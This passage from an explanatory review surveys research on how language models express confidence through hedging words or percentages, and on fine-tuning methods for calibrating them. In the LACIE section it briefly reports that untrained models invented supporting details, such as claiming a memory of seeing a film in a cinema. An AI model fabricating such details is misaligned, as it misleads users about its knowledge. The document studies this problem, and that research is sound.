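The published table gives GPT-4o a fitted value of 0.36 for "very likely" and 0 for "likely", but these values don't show how often its answers are right when it uses those phrases. The values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, and every one is a multiple of 1/31, which suggests that Duan and colleagues rescaled or ranked the scores before printing them. The fit also uses only 300 questions per dataset, so many of the 115 phrases can have appeared only a few times.

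To stabilize its estimates for rare phrases, the method pulls the values of similar phrases together, measuring similarity by the three-part sequences they share. If these are sequences of letters, "likely" and "unlikely" count as very similar because they share four of their six distinct triples. The prompt also asked for hedges without adding "if you are unsure", so some of them may not express uncertainty.

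The order of the phrases is better evidence than the numbers. GPT-4o's "almost certain" answers were less reliable than its "I think" answers, the reverse of what a human reader would assume. Models share this pattern at least partly, since values learned from one model's answers on SciQ predicted another's with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.72. These are mostly 2024 models, and Duan and colleagues compared only GPT-4o's values with the human ones.

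### Does a hedge keep its value on new questions?

If a model gives confidence words its own meanings, they are useful only if those meanings stay the same from one subject to the next. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this by measuring how often a model's answers were correct when it used each hedge. If GPT-4o writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers and gets 40 right, "fairly certain" has a value of 0.80 for GPT-4o on that dataset. The study covered seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and seven datasets on subjects such as common sense, maths, medicine and law.

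The values fitted to the hedges had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.18 on questions from a different dataset. Asking the same models for a percentage gave an average error of 0.17. The fitted hedges had lower error than the percentages on the same dataset for every model except GPT-4o, and higher error on the different dataset for every model except Llama. The comparison somewhat favours the hedges, because the percentages were not fitted.

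How often answers with a given hedge were correct mostly followed the difficulty of the dataset. Across datasets, the accuracy of a hedge and the overall accuracy of the model had an average correlation of 0.76. The ranking of hedges by accuracy also changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar experiment that measures consistency instead of accuracy. It defines a hedge's value as how reliably the model repeats the claims it attaches the hedge to. The experiment covered 11 datasets and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt allowed at most one hedge per sentence, for when the model was uncertain. The values again changed between datasets. Depending on the model, the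 average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on the same dataset and between 0.12 and 0.29 on a different one. But the ranking of hedges looked fairly stable this time, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about ranking comes from counting the absence of any hedge as a marker in the 2026 experiment. Flat statements usually go with high consistency on every dataset, so this marker sits near the top of each list and makes the lists look alike. The study reports results for five of the models with this marker left out.

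| Model | Rank correlation with unhedged answers | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Apart from Qwen3-1.7B, these models preserve the distinction between hedging and not hedging much better than the distinctions among hedges. Excluding unhedged answers brings most of the correlations much closer to the average of 0.21 that Liu and colleagues found by counting only explicit hedges. "Fairly stable" therefore somewhat overstates how consistently models order their hedges.

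The values are also bunched together. The 2026 study divides the standard deviation of a model's hedge values on a dataset by their mean, and gets between 0.08 and 0.29. At 0.08, a model whose hedges average 0.90 would have most of them between about 0.83 and 0.97. This explains why Gemini 3.1 Pro has both the lowest error on new datasets (0.12) and the lowest rank correlation (0.32). Its hedges all stand for nearly the same value, so their values change little between datasets, but small changes are enough to reorder them.

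Telling models in a prompt that they are good at sensing their own uncertainty made the bunching worse, although the same prompt had improved faithfulness, as judged by human readings, in earlier work. In the 2026 experiment, it cut the relative spread of hedge values from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hedges sounded more appropriate to a reader but reflected differences in the model's consistency less well.

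Larger models' hedge values were more stable in both studies. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.88 between a model's accuracy and how much its hedge values varied across datasets, though they tested only seven models. However, larger models did not have wider gaps between hedges, and in the 2026 experiment their hedge values tended to be closer together.

### Keeping the order, losing the probability

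The value of a hedge can change even when the model uses it in the same way. Suppose a model writes "I think", "likely" and "almost certain" in 20%, 50% and 30% of its correct answers, and in 40%, 50% and 10% of its wrong ones. It keeps to these proportions whatever the subject, but it gets 80% of trivia questions right and only 50% of legal ones.

| Hedge | Share correct on trivia | Share correct on law |
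|---|---|---|
| I think | 67% | 33% |
| Likely | 80% | 50% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 75% |

The phrases are in the same order in both columns, and the AUROC is 0.65 in each subject. But a phrase map fitted to the trivia answers, which is perfectly calibrated there, has an ECE of 0.28 on the legal ones. "Likely" is the extreme case, because the model uses it at the same rate in right and wrong answers, so answers with that word are only as accurate as the model's answers on that subject overall. The correlation of 0.76 between the accuracy of hedges and that of the model suggests that real hedges behave much like this.

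Suppose a developer trains a model to hedge on trivia questions, with a phrase map that puts "likely" at 0.75. The model can learn to write "likely" on trivia answers that are right three times in four. For the word to keep that value on legal questions, the model has to recognize that these questions are harder for it, and write "likely" less often and "I think" more often. Training on one subject doesn't teach this, but training on several subjects of different difficulty might. A developer can check by testing the model on a subject left out of training.

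A model that wrote 67%, 80% and 92% in place of the three hedges would be just as wrong about the law, but people would notice the error more easily. Anyone with the results can see that answers marked 80% are overconfident if only half of them are right. If half the answers marked "likely" are right, that looks wrong only to someone who has decided what probability "likely" stands for.

The order of the confidence words alone is enough to decide which answers to check first, but only within one subject. "Almost certain" on law is less reliable than "likely" on trivia, so an editor who checks both subjects together and starts with the "likely" answers will spend time on the wrong ones.

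### Do hedges, refusals and numbers come from the same place?

If one internal mechanism produced all of a model's expressions of uncertainty, training the model to hedge might also improve its percentages and refusals. Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for such a mechanism in Qwen3-4B, using the puzzles about a pencil in one of three boxes. They trained no new behavior into the model but studied it with transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate parts of a model through many "features". Only a few features are active at a time, which makes it easier to see what each one does.

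Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for features that were more active when the evidence left the question open and that also pushed the next word towards "might" or "could" and away from "is". Suppressing the top 20 on puzzles that the model had correctly hedged cut its success rate from 99% to zero. When they instead suppressed the 20 features most associated with certainty, the model still gave firm answers. They conclude that the model answers firmly by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides that default. On this account, the model sounds overconfident whenever the override is too weak.

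Boosting the same 20 features corrected the model's wording on 32 of the 34 puzzles where it had wrongly sounded certain. It also changed the response to "I don't know" in 30 of the 82 cases where the model had wrongly committed to an answer, so hedges and refusals seem to share part of their mechanism. With ratings from 1 to 5, it corrected only one of 241 errors. The average rating fell as the boost grew, but hardly ever by enough to change the answer. These rating results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the features generalise across all three ways of expressing uncertainty.

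Mazzaccara and colleagues attribute this to the model having already put about 95% of its probability on "5" in these cases, which left the features little room to act. The design may also have contributed. They chose the features partly because they push the model towards "might" and "could", so it isn't surprising that the features work best on words. The rating prompt is also ambiguous. It asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes/no question without having it answer first, so a "5" could mean the model was certain that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

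The features also affect answers outside the puzzles. When Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted them on 140 questions about everyday and far-fetched events, the answers became more tentative, especially for the far-fetched ones. Without the boost, when asked whether someone could eat soup using a bucket, the model began its answer with "Yes, someone could technically...". With the boost, it called the question playful or hypothetical.

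These results come from one small model that was not fine-tuned to express uncertainty in any format. They give some hope that training a model to hedge would also make it refuse more sensibly, but no reason to expect it to improve the numbers.

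## How are models trained to state numbers or hedges?

To train a model to state its confidence, a developer usually writes the confidence label into the model's answer as a number or a hedge and fine-tunes the model on the result. A developer can also leave the wording open and reward the model when a reader draws the right conclusion from its text. (Control tokens, which ask for a chosen strength of hedging, and rewriting a finished answer are other ways to get hedged text.)

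### What ordinary fine-tuning teaches about numbers

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the token loss. The model computes a probability for each token of the target text, given the question and the tokens before it, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

$$L = -\sum_t \ln P(y_t \mid \text{question}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the label for the Opera House answer is 0.72, so the target text ends in "Confidence: 72%". Two models that write "72" as one token, as Llama 3 models do, both give it a probability of 0.10, but one puts the remaining 0.90 on "71" and the other puts it on "5". The loss for this token is −ln 0.10 = 2.30 for both models, because it depends only on the probability of the target token. The second model's mistake is much worse for a user. If such answers are right 72% of the time, writing "71%" raises the expected Brier score from 0.2016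 to 0.2017, while writing "5%" raises it to 0.6505.

The token loss therefore doesn't teach the order of the numbers. Models can learn some of the order anyway, since they have seen numbers in ordinary text and similar questions tend to have similar labels. If the label is "72" and the model writes numbers digit by digit, "71" gets partial credit for its first digit, but "69" gets no more credit for its first digit than "19".

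Hedges have the same problem. If the target is "likely", the token loss doesn't count "very likely" as a smaller error than "impossible". It even penalises a synonym that the phrase map assigns the same probability.

The loss also affects which number the model writes. A developer could skip the estimate and label each right answer 100% and each wrong answer 0%. On questions like the Opera House one, the token loss is then lowest when the model gives "100" a probability of 0.72 and "0" a probability of 0.28. These token probabilities are calibrated, but a model that always writes its most probable token will write "100%" on every such question.

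### A failed attempt on Gemma 3 4B

The 2026 study *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried token-loss training on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that wrote near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of test questions. The study was pre-registered, meaning its author publicly committed to the procedure and a stopping rule before collecting the results.

The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the question's confidence label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The training text was the model's most frequent answer followed by this percentage. The plan was to keep only the questions whose most frequent answer was correct, to avoid training on false statements.

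On 1,000 new trivia questions, the model trained as planned was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and it also answered fewer questions correctly. The author then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan.

| | AUROC | Accuracy | Answers with near-maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
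| Trained with the filter | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| Trained without the filter | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |

According to the study, the model learned to write 95% because of the filter. The model had answered 963 questions correctly all ten times and 729 incorrectly all ten times. The filter removed 893 questions, including almost all those with low labels, so nearly every remaining target was 95%.

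The experiment used only percentages as targets, so it can't show whether hedges would have done better. But the cause it identifies doesn't depend on the format. If nearly every target had ended in "almost certain", the model would have learned to write "almost certain".

The second attempt worked better, but the model wrote only two numbers. It gave 95% on 498 questions and was right on 77.1% of them, and it gave 5% on 494 and was right on 22.3%. Its ECE on these answers was about 0.18. If it had written 77% and 22% instead, its Brier score would have been about 0.175 instead of 0.206. The token loss would be expected to produce this result, since 85% of the labels were at the ends of the scale and the model wrote whichever label was more probable. Changing the format to phrases wouldn't fix this, because a phrase map would turn the same labels into "almost certain" and "highly unlikely".

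A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled percentages had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement came from the labels and not from practice with the format. The study also reports that the trained model recovers about 77.5% of the discrimination of the ten-answer labels. This figure is generous because it divides the model's AUROC of 0.774 by the labels' 0.999, although chance is 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the model recovers about 55%. The labels are a very strong standard because they count correct answers, which requires an answer key.

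Accuracy fell by the same amount with and without the filter, so the false answers in the larger training set probably didn't cause the drop. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. Training on 2,000 trivia questions can't have added that much knowledge, so the gain more likely came from the model learning to give shorter, more regular answers.

### Scoring the number itself

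Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, replaced the token loss with one that takes account of how far each number is from the outcome. Their method doesn't need a confidence label. The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:". For the next token, the method takes the model's scores for the numbers 0 to 100, ignores all other tokens, and rescales the scores into weights *w* that add up to 1. A checker then decides whether the answer is right (*y* = 1) or wrong (*y* = 0), and the loss is

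$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} w_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

with *N* = 100. Li and colleagues call this the tokenized Brier score. It is the average Brier score of all the numbers the model might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. The table works it out for a model that puts all its weight on three numbers.

| Number | Weight | Brier score if the answer is right | Brier score if it is wrong |
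|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 72% | 0.3 | 0.0784 | 0.5184 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| Weighted average | | 0.115 | 0.697 |

Training moves weight from 5% towards the higher numbers when the answer is right, and the other way when it is wrong. The weight on the numbers in between changes less, so the model learns their order from the loss.

If answers of this kind are right a share *q* of the time, the expected loss is

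$$q(1-q) + \sum_{i} w_i\left(\frac{i}{N} - q\right)^2$$

As with the ordinary Brier score, only the second term depends on what the model writes. That term is smallest when all the weight is on the number closest to *q*, so the loss is proper. For the model in the table, with *q* = 0.72, the expected loss is 0.278, and moving all the weight to 72% lowers it to 0.2016. This also solves the problem of a model that always writes "100%", because the expected loss is lowest when the model writes 72%, even though the checker only marks answers right or wrong.

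Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, and tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets. The figures are averages over all five.

| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |

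Calibration improved a lot for two of the models, but Qwen stayed badly overconfident even on new questions from HotpotQA, where its ECE fell only from 0.631 to 0.421. Calibrated confidence minimises a proper loss, but training may stop well short of that minimum. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on the data, the model and the optimisation. Discrimination improved too, although with an AUROC below 0.7, many wrong answers still have high confidence.

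The method needs only 2,000 questions with one answer each, and training took four minutes on four graphics cards. SaySelf, an earlier method that estimates a label by sampling 100 answers per question, used nine million answers, took two hours, and was less well calibrated on average for all three models. Answers mostly stayed as accurate as before, though accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, fell by three to six points. With Llama, Li and colleagues had to keep some of the ordinary token loss, because without it the model sometimes left out the confidence or repeated itself.

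Much of the information the method uses may already be in the model. When Li and colleagues trained only a copy of Llama's final layer to produce the confidence, the average ECE was 0.131 and the AUROC was 0.656, a little worse than with the full method.

The choice of training questions mattered more. Training Llama on school maths instead of HotpotQA raised its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.041 to 0.231 and lowered its ECE on maths from 0.128 to 0.075. The calibration of trained numbers therefore depends on the subject, as the values of hedges were also found to do.

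Li and colleagues also tested whether training models to state numbers improved the confidence they stated in words. When asked to write "high", "medium" or "low", the trained Llama had an average AUROC of 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the untrained model. They didn't compute an ECE because they considered the three words to have no defined probabilities, although their prompt defines "high" as 66–100%.

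They then asked the models to express uncertainty in their own words and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each response implied.

| Llama 3.1 8B | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, number | 0.277 | 0.592 |
| Untrained, own words | 0.191 | 0.624 |
| Trained on numbers, number | 0.108 | 0.674 |
| Trained on numbers, own words | 0.148 | 0.682 |

Before training, words were better calibrated than numbers, as in the comparisons of prompted models. After training on numbers, numbers were better calibrated, but words had improved too. This suggests that what a model learns from one format may carry over to the other. However, GPT-4o had access to the answers, and judge models tend to favour claims they rate as true, which may have inflated the results for words.

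### Putting a hedge into the answer

For hedges, the developer needs a phrase map to turn each label into words. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, used one to finetune two sizes of Google's Gemini 1.0, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Their method has five steps.

1. The model gives four answers to each question.
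2. It sees each answer again and judges whether it is true or false. Its confidence is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".
3. Isotonic regression corrects these scores. This method fits a function that never decreases to a small set of answers whose correctness is known. If answers with a raw score of 0.85 are right 72% of the time, 0.85 becomes 0.72.
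4. The phrase map converts the corrected score into a phrase.
5. The phrase goes into the answer, and the model trains on the result with the ordinary token loss.

Chaudhry and colleagues based their eight-level map on the University of Illinois survey. The table gives one or two phrases for each level, starting from the lowest.

| Example phrases | Probability |
|---|---|
| Impossible | 0.00–0.01 |
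| Highly unlikely, improbable | 0.02–0.17 |
| Unlikely, I doubt | 0.18–0.39 |
| Chances are about even | 0.40–0.62 |
| Probably, I believe | 0.63–0.74 |
| Likely, very good chance | 0.75–0.86 |
| Highly likely, almost certain | 0.87–0.99 |
| Certain | 1.00 |

With a label of 0.72, the model would write that the Opera House "probably" opened in 1973, or "quite likely" under the map of Eikema and colleagues. The survey's median for "likely" is 70%, which is outside the band this map gives the word. A model that follows the map perfectly will therefore write "likely" for answers that are right about 80% of the time, and many readers will take it to mean 70%.

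Chaudhry and colleagues limited the number of training examples at each level so that no single phrase could dominate, which protects against what went wrong with Gemma 3 4B. They also tried removing answers according to whether they were correct, but this made no significant difference.

Chaudhry and colleagues compared three places for the phrase expressing confidence: before the answer, after it, and worked into it by another model prompted to do so. Placing it after the answer gave the lowest calibration error on both datasets they trained on, TriviaQA and the unambiguous questions from AmbigQA. Models trained this way were well calibrated on held-out questions, regardless of size or instruction tuning. They suggest that putting the phrase at the end makes training easier because it can't change which answer the model gives. A model that has already written "it is unlikely that" may choose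 a different answer than it otherwise would.

Another likely reason is that a model can judge an answer better once it has written it. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with percentages. The trained Llama's average ECE was 0.108 when the number came after the answer and 0.177 when it came first. But a number that comes after the answer may still not depend on it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a newer method, ADVICE, whose developers identified confidence that doesn't depend on the answer as a main cause of overconfidence and trained models to base their confidence on the answer.

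Chaudhry and colleagues tested only short answers with a single claim. In a paragraph, woven hedges may still be worth some loss of calibration.

The phrases that the map assigns to low probabilities produce odd sentences. In an example from the weaving prompt, the answer to which record label signed the Rolling Stones is "I doubt that it is umg". This suggests that the label isn't UMG, so a reader may be left with no answer. "UMG. Confidence: 30%" and "It might be UMG, but I'm not sure" express the same probability without this problem. Below 50%, a phrase map for a model's own answers should probably use different words from those that a survey of probability words suggests.

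The method also depends on good labels. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, the models' true-or-false judgements were poorly calibrated, and isotonic regression helped only a little. Chaudhry and colleagues left that dataset out of the fine-tuning. Training on hedges can't make a model doubt a misconception if the labels assign it high confidence. Their evaluation also converts each phrase back into a probability with the same map that produced it, so a good score shows that the model has learned the map, but not that people would read the phrases the same way.

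### Rewarding text that helps a reader forecast

A developer can avoid choosing a phrase map by training on what a reader concludes from the text. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if someone who relies on its text makes calibrated forecasts. The model writes a paragraph on a topic, and a reader then gets a related question, ignores prior knowledge, and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

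In one paragraph about a classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel, the trained model gives a 75% chance to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% to some other book. A reader who copies these numbers assigns a probability of 0.75 to the correct answer, *Treasure Island*, so the reward is ln 0.75 = −0.29. If *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* had been correct, the reward would have been ln 0.15 = −1.90.

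This logarithmic score is proper, like the Brier score, but it penalizes false certainty much more. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model's preferred one is right 72% of the time. The average reward is −0.59 if the reader hears 72%, −0.72 at 90% and −2.58 at 100%. The last figure uses the floor of 0.0001 that Band and colleagues put on the probability of the correct answer. Under the Brier score, the average penalty rises only from 0.2016 at 72% to 0.28 at 100%.

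Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages, using trivia questions turned into requests such as "Write a paragraph about...". The first stage taught it to express confidence. Before this training, the model wrote eight paragraphs on each topic. Claude 2 summarised them into one and based the confidence in each claim on how many of the eight paragraphs contained it. Band and colleagues then trained the model on 10,000 of these summaries with the token loss.

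The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out texts and is adjusted towards those with higher rewards. Having a person or a large model read every paragraph would have cost too much, so two smaller models imitated a reader. One listed the answers the paragraph proposed, and the other gave each answer a probability. One penalty kept these probabilities adding up to 1, and another kept the text close to what the model wrote after the first stage.

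Band and colleagues compared the result with a Llama 2 model they had trained to be accurate but not to express confidence. The columns show the ECE of the readers' forecasts.

| Test | Trained for accuracy only | After the first stage | After the second stage | Accuracy after the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 | 64.7% |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 | 60.1% |
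| Jeopardy questions | 0.359 | 0.162 | 0.088 | 65.7% |
| SciQ | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 | 56.9% |
| BioASQ, biomedical questions | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 | 38.9% |
| Biographies, per claim | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 | 46.8% |

The first column makes the method look better than it should, because the comparison model expresses no doubt. Readers are therefore nearly always certain, and the model's ECE is its error rate. On TriviaQA, for example, 36.7% of the forecasts based on its text were wrong. The drop from the second column to the third is better evidence for training on a reader's forecasts, and it appears in every row. The result for human readers also matters, because the reward came from simulated readers. In the same setting, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.212 on TriviaQA when prompted to state probabilities, although it was right far more often.

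Calibration was worse on questions less like trivia. Accuracy was 65% on TriviaQA and 39% on BioASQ. If most of the error on BioASQ was overconfidence, readers' average confidence there was about 73%, and it can't have been much above 75% on TriviaQA. The model seems to have hedged about as much on hard questions as on easy ones.

Band and colleagues note that some of the gain in accuracy on the biographies came from vaguer claims. One paragraph ends by expressing certainty that a racing-car designer "has had a profound impact" on Formula 1, a claim that is easy to get right but gives the reader little information.

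The trained model stated its confidence in both numbers and words. Band and colleagues printed two randomly chosen paragraphs from each of the four sets of questions. Five of these paragraphs divide the probability among several possible answers, using percentages such as 70%, 20% and 10%. The other three settle on one answer and use words such as "I believe" and "I am certain". The biographies mix phrases such as "I am confident" with percentages, mostly 50% or 75%.

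This mixture may partly reflect the reward, because a percentage makes the intended probability clear. But the model had already learned percentages from Claude's summaries, so the experiment can't show that it would have used them on its own. Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of the statements are unambiguous, and they leave open how closely models and people agree on what the vaguer ones mean. They still needed a map from phrases to probabilities, but only at the end, when they scored the biographies. For this, they gave Claude 2 a short list of phrases with probabilities from a study of people and let it work out values for the rest.

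### Rewarding answers that a listener judges correctly

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a simpler reader who only accepts or rejects an answer. They had Mistral-7B, a small open model, answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second copy of the model acted as the listener and estimated how likely it was to accept each answer. It was meant to judge only by how confident the answer sounded, but its own knowledge affected its estimates, so they replaced the answer with a marker before giving it the response. They counted a response as accepted if its probability was above 0.66, the median for the training data, so the listener accepted half of the training responses regardless of how many were correct.

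Each response then fell into one of four groups, which Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ranked.

| Answer | Listener | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Best |
| Wrong | Rejects | Best |
| Right | Rejects | Middle |
| Wrong | Accepts | Worst |

One study paired responses to the same question and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. About 14,000 pairs were enough to train versions of Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B.

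The ranking favours caution. Suppose the three ranks are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points, and the listener accepts every answer that sounds sure and rejects every answer that sounds unsure. If an answer is right with probability *q*, sounding sure earns *q* points on average and sounding unsure earns 1 − 0.5*q*, so sounding sure is better only when *q* is above two-thirds. The actual training uses only the order of the ranks, so this threshold is just an illustration. But the example shows that an answer that is right 72% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time get the same incentive, so nothing teaches the model to sound more sure of the second.

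On held-out trivia questions, again with Mistral-7B as the listener, training raised the AUROC by an average of 20.7 points across the three models and lowered the ECE by 7.8 points. In a test on 100 questions, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from a trained model and about the same number of right answers. Training on trivia also raised the models' truthfulness on TruthfulQA by 28 points on that benchmark's own measure.

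Stengel-Eskin and colleagues highlight changes in the trained model's wording. It hedged more when it was unsure, and it sounded more authoritative and gave more detail when it was right. It also said "I don't know" more often when it was likely to be wrong, although they had not trained it specifically to refuse. Untrained models often made up details to support their answers, such as a memory of seeing a film in the cinema. A reader can't easily check whether a confident tone reflects knowledge, and no phrase map covers tone.

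Li and colleagues later retrained LACIE on HotpotQA and tested it with percentages. It was better calibrated than the untrained models, lowering Llama's average ECE from 0.277 to 0.239, but much worse than their own method. Llama's accuracy also fell from 36.2% to 18.5% on HotpotQA and from 74.4% to 53.6% on TriviaQA. Refusals may explain part of this, since they count as wrong answers. The comparison puts LACIE at a disadvantage because it trains a model to sound sure or unsure, never to write a percentage. Stengel-Eskin has since worked on numerical confidence too. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2026 paper in which he and Wang calibrate a model's stated confidence using wrong alternatives that the model generates itself.

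## Which format gives better calibration after fine-tuning?

Most of the methods above train a model on only one format. Finding out which format works better requires training the same model on each and comparing the results. Three studies have done this in some form, and a fourth compared trained hedges with untrained numbers. None found a large and consistent advantage for either format, and each has a design gap that keeps it from settling the question.

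### Percentages and five names in GPT-3

The best-known comparison is in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned the largest GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model now several generations old, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They used 21 kinds of question, such as addition, rounding and finding remainders, and split them into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. GPT-3 answered 100 questions from each sub-task, and the share it got right became the confidence label for all 100 answers.

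Suppose GPT-3 gets 44 out of 100 subtractions of one type right. In the percentage version, the training target is "44%" after all 100 answers, right or wrong. In the words version, the researchers divided the scale into five equal ranges with a word for each, so the target is the word for 40–60%. To score the model, they converted each word back to the midpoint of its range, which is 50% here.

These labels are crude. The answer "10 × 10 = 100" can get a low label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. Li and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume the same uncertainty for every question in a category. Lin, Hilton and Evans acknowledged the problem and stopped training after about 2,700 of the roughly 10,000 examples, once the squared error on individual training answers had stopped falling. Both formats used the same labels, so the crudeness of the labels doesn't favour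 either one.

They trained one set of models on addition, subtraction and rounding, and another on multiplication, division and related tasks. They tested each set of models on the other set's tasks and on questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3's median accuracy across sub-tasks was 65% on the questions with several right answers, compared with 21% on the addition group. The table gives the squared error, which is the Brier score multiplied by 100. The last column gives the error from assigning every answer the single confidence that scored best on the training questions.

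| Trained on | Tested on | Percentages | Five words | One fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | Several right answers | 22.0 | 29.0 | 34.1 |
| Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division | 15.5 | 12.7 | 15.3 |
| Multiplication and division | Addition and subtraction | 17.0 | 16.4 | 20.1 |
| Multiplication and division | Several right answers | 36.3 | 30.5 | 40.1 |

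Percentages were better calibrated by 7.0 points in the first comparison, and words were better by 2.8, 0.6 and 5.8 points in the other three. The average scores were 22.7 for percentages and 22.2 for words, where lower is better. Lin, Hilton and Evans concluded that the two formats perform similarly, which is fair on average. But on the questions with several right answers, percentages were 7.0 points better after one kind of training and 5.8 points worse after the other. The choice of training questions mattered more than the format, and the scores were published without margins of error, so it is unclear how much of the difference between formats is chance.

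Neither format did well on those questions. Three of the four results are worse than 25.0, the score a model gets by writing "50%" after every answer. Most training labels were low, and the models kept stating low confidence on questions that GPT-3 could often answer.

### What the five words were

The abstract of the 2022 paper gives "high confidence" as an example of what the model writes, and the first figure shows "Medium". But according to an appendix, the experiment used the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" throughout, because they worked very slightly better than "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest".

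GPT-3 therefore learned, for example, to write one of the names after answers of a type that it gets right 80–100% of the time. The name had no earlier meaning as a level of confidence, so the model had nothing to draw on and a reader would need the key to understand it. The experiment shows that GPT-3 can sort its answers into five groups about as usefully as it can put percentages on them. It doesn't test hedges such as "likely", which a model has read millions of times before fine-tuning. That familiarity could make the word easier to learn or interfere with the meaning the developer wants. The paper's only hint about this is the slightly worse result for "low" and "high", which is reported without numbers.

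GPT-3 seems to have treated percentages much like names too. Lin, Hilton and Evans found that the fine-tuned model apparently wrote a number such as "96%" only if that exact number had appeared in training. This fits with the token loss, which doesn't teach the order of the numbers. In effect, they compared a long list of labels (percentages) with a short one (words).

The model's most probable word also leaves out some of what it has learned. In a variant called expected-value decoding, the researchers averaged the possible confidences, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gives equal probability to the words for 70% and 50%, its expected value is 60%, which none of the five words expresses. The table shows the squared error for the models trained on addition and subtraction.

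| | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, most probable | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Percentages, expected value | 21.5 | 15.0 |
| Five words, most probable | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| Five words, expected value | 26.0 | 12.7 |

Averaging helped the five words most where they had done worst, but they were still 4.5 points behind percentages there. On multiplication and division, it left their squared error unchanged and raised their calibration error from 10.6 to 13.3. Averaging also needs the token probabilities, and a user who reads "sam" can't see how close the model came to writing "matt".

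To check that GPT-3 wasn't just writing low confidence for questions with long numbers, the researchers compared its stated confidence with a simple statistical model fitted to surface features such as the number of digits and the operation. They report that stated confidence did better, citing figures for the five-word version, which beat the simple model by 5.0 points on multiplication and division but by only 0.7 on questions with several right answers. The percentage version beat it by 2.2 and 7.7 points, respectively. Both formats capture more information than the surface features do, but how much more depends on the test. The errors of the two formats were also highly correlated across sub-tasks, which suggests that they express much the same underlying estimate.

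### Confidence in front of an answer

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) did use real hedges. They wanted to train a model to refuse questions it can't answer, and they tested whether stating confidence on the others helps. They used 8,000 trivia questions and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, also an old model by now. The model answered each question ten times, and the share of correct answers became the confidence label.

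If all ten answers were wrong, the target text was a refusal. Otherwise it was one of the correct answers with a statement of confidence in front. In the numeric version, a label of 0.7 gave a target beginning "I'm about 70% confident to answer the question correctly", followed by a stock phrase and the answer. The verbal version had five openings, apparently in this order from least to most confident:

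- "I'm really not sure about this, but"
- "I'm not completely sure about this, but"
- "I don't have strong feelings either way, but"
- "I'm fairly confident that"
- "I'm absolutely certain that"

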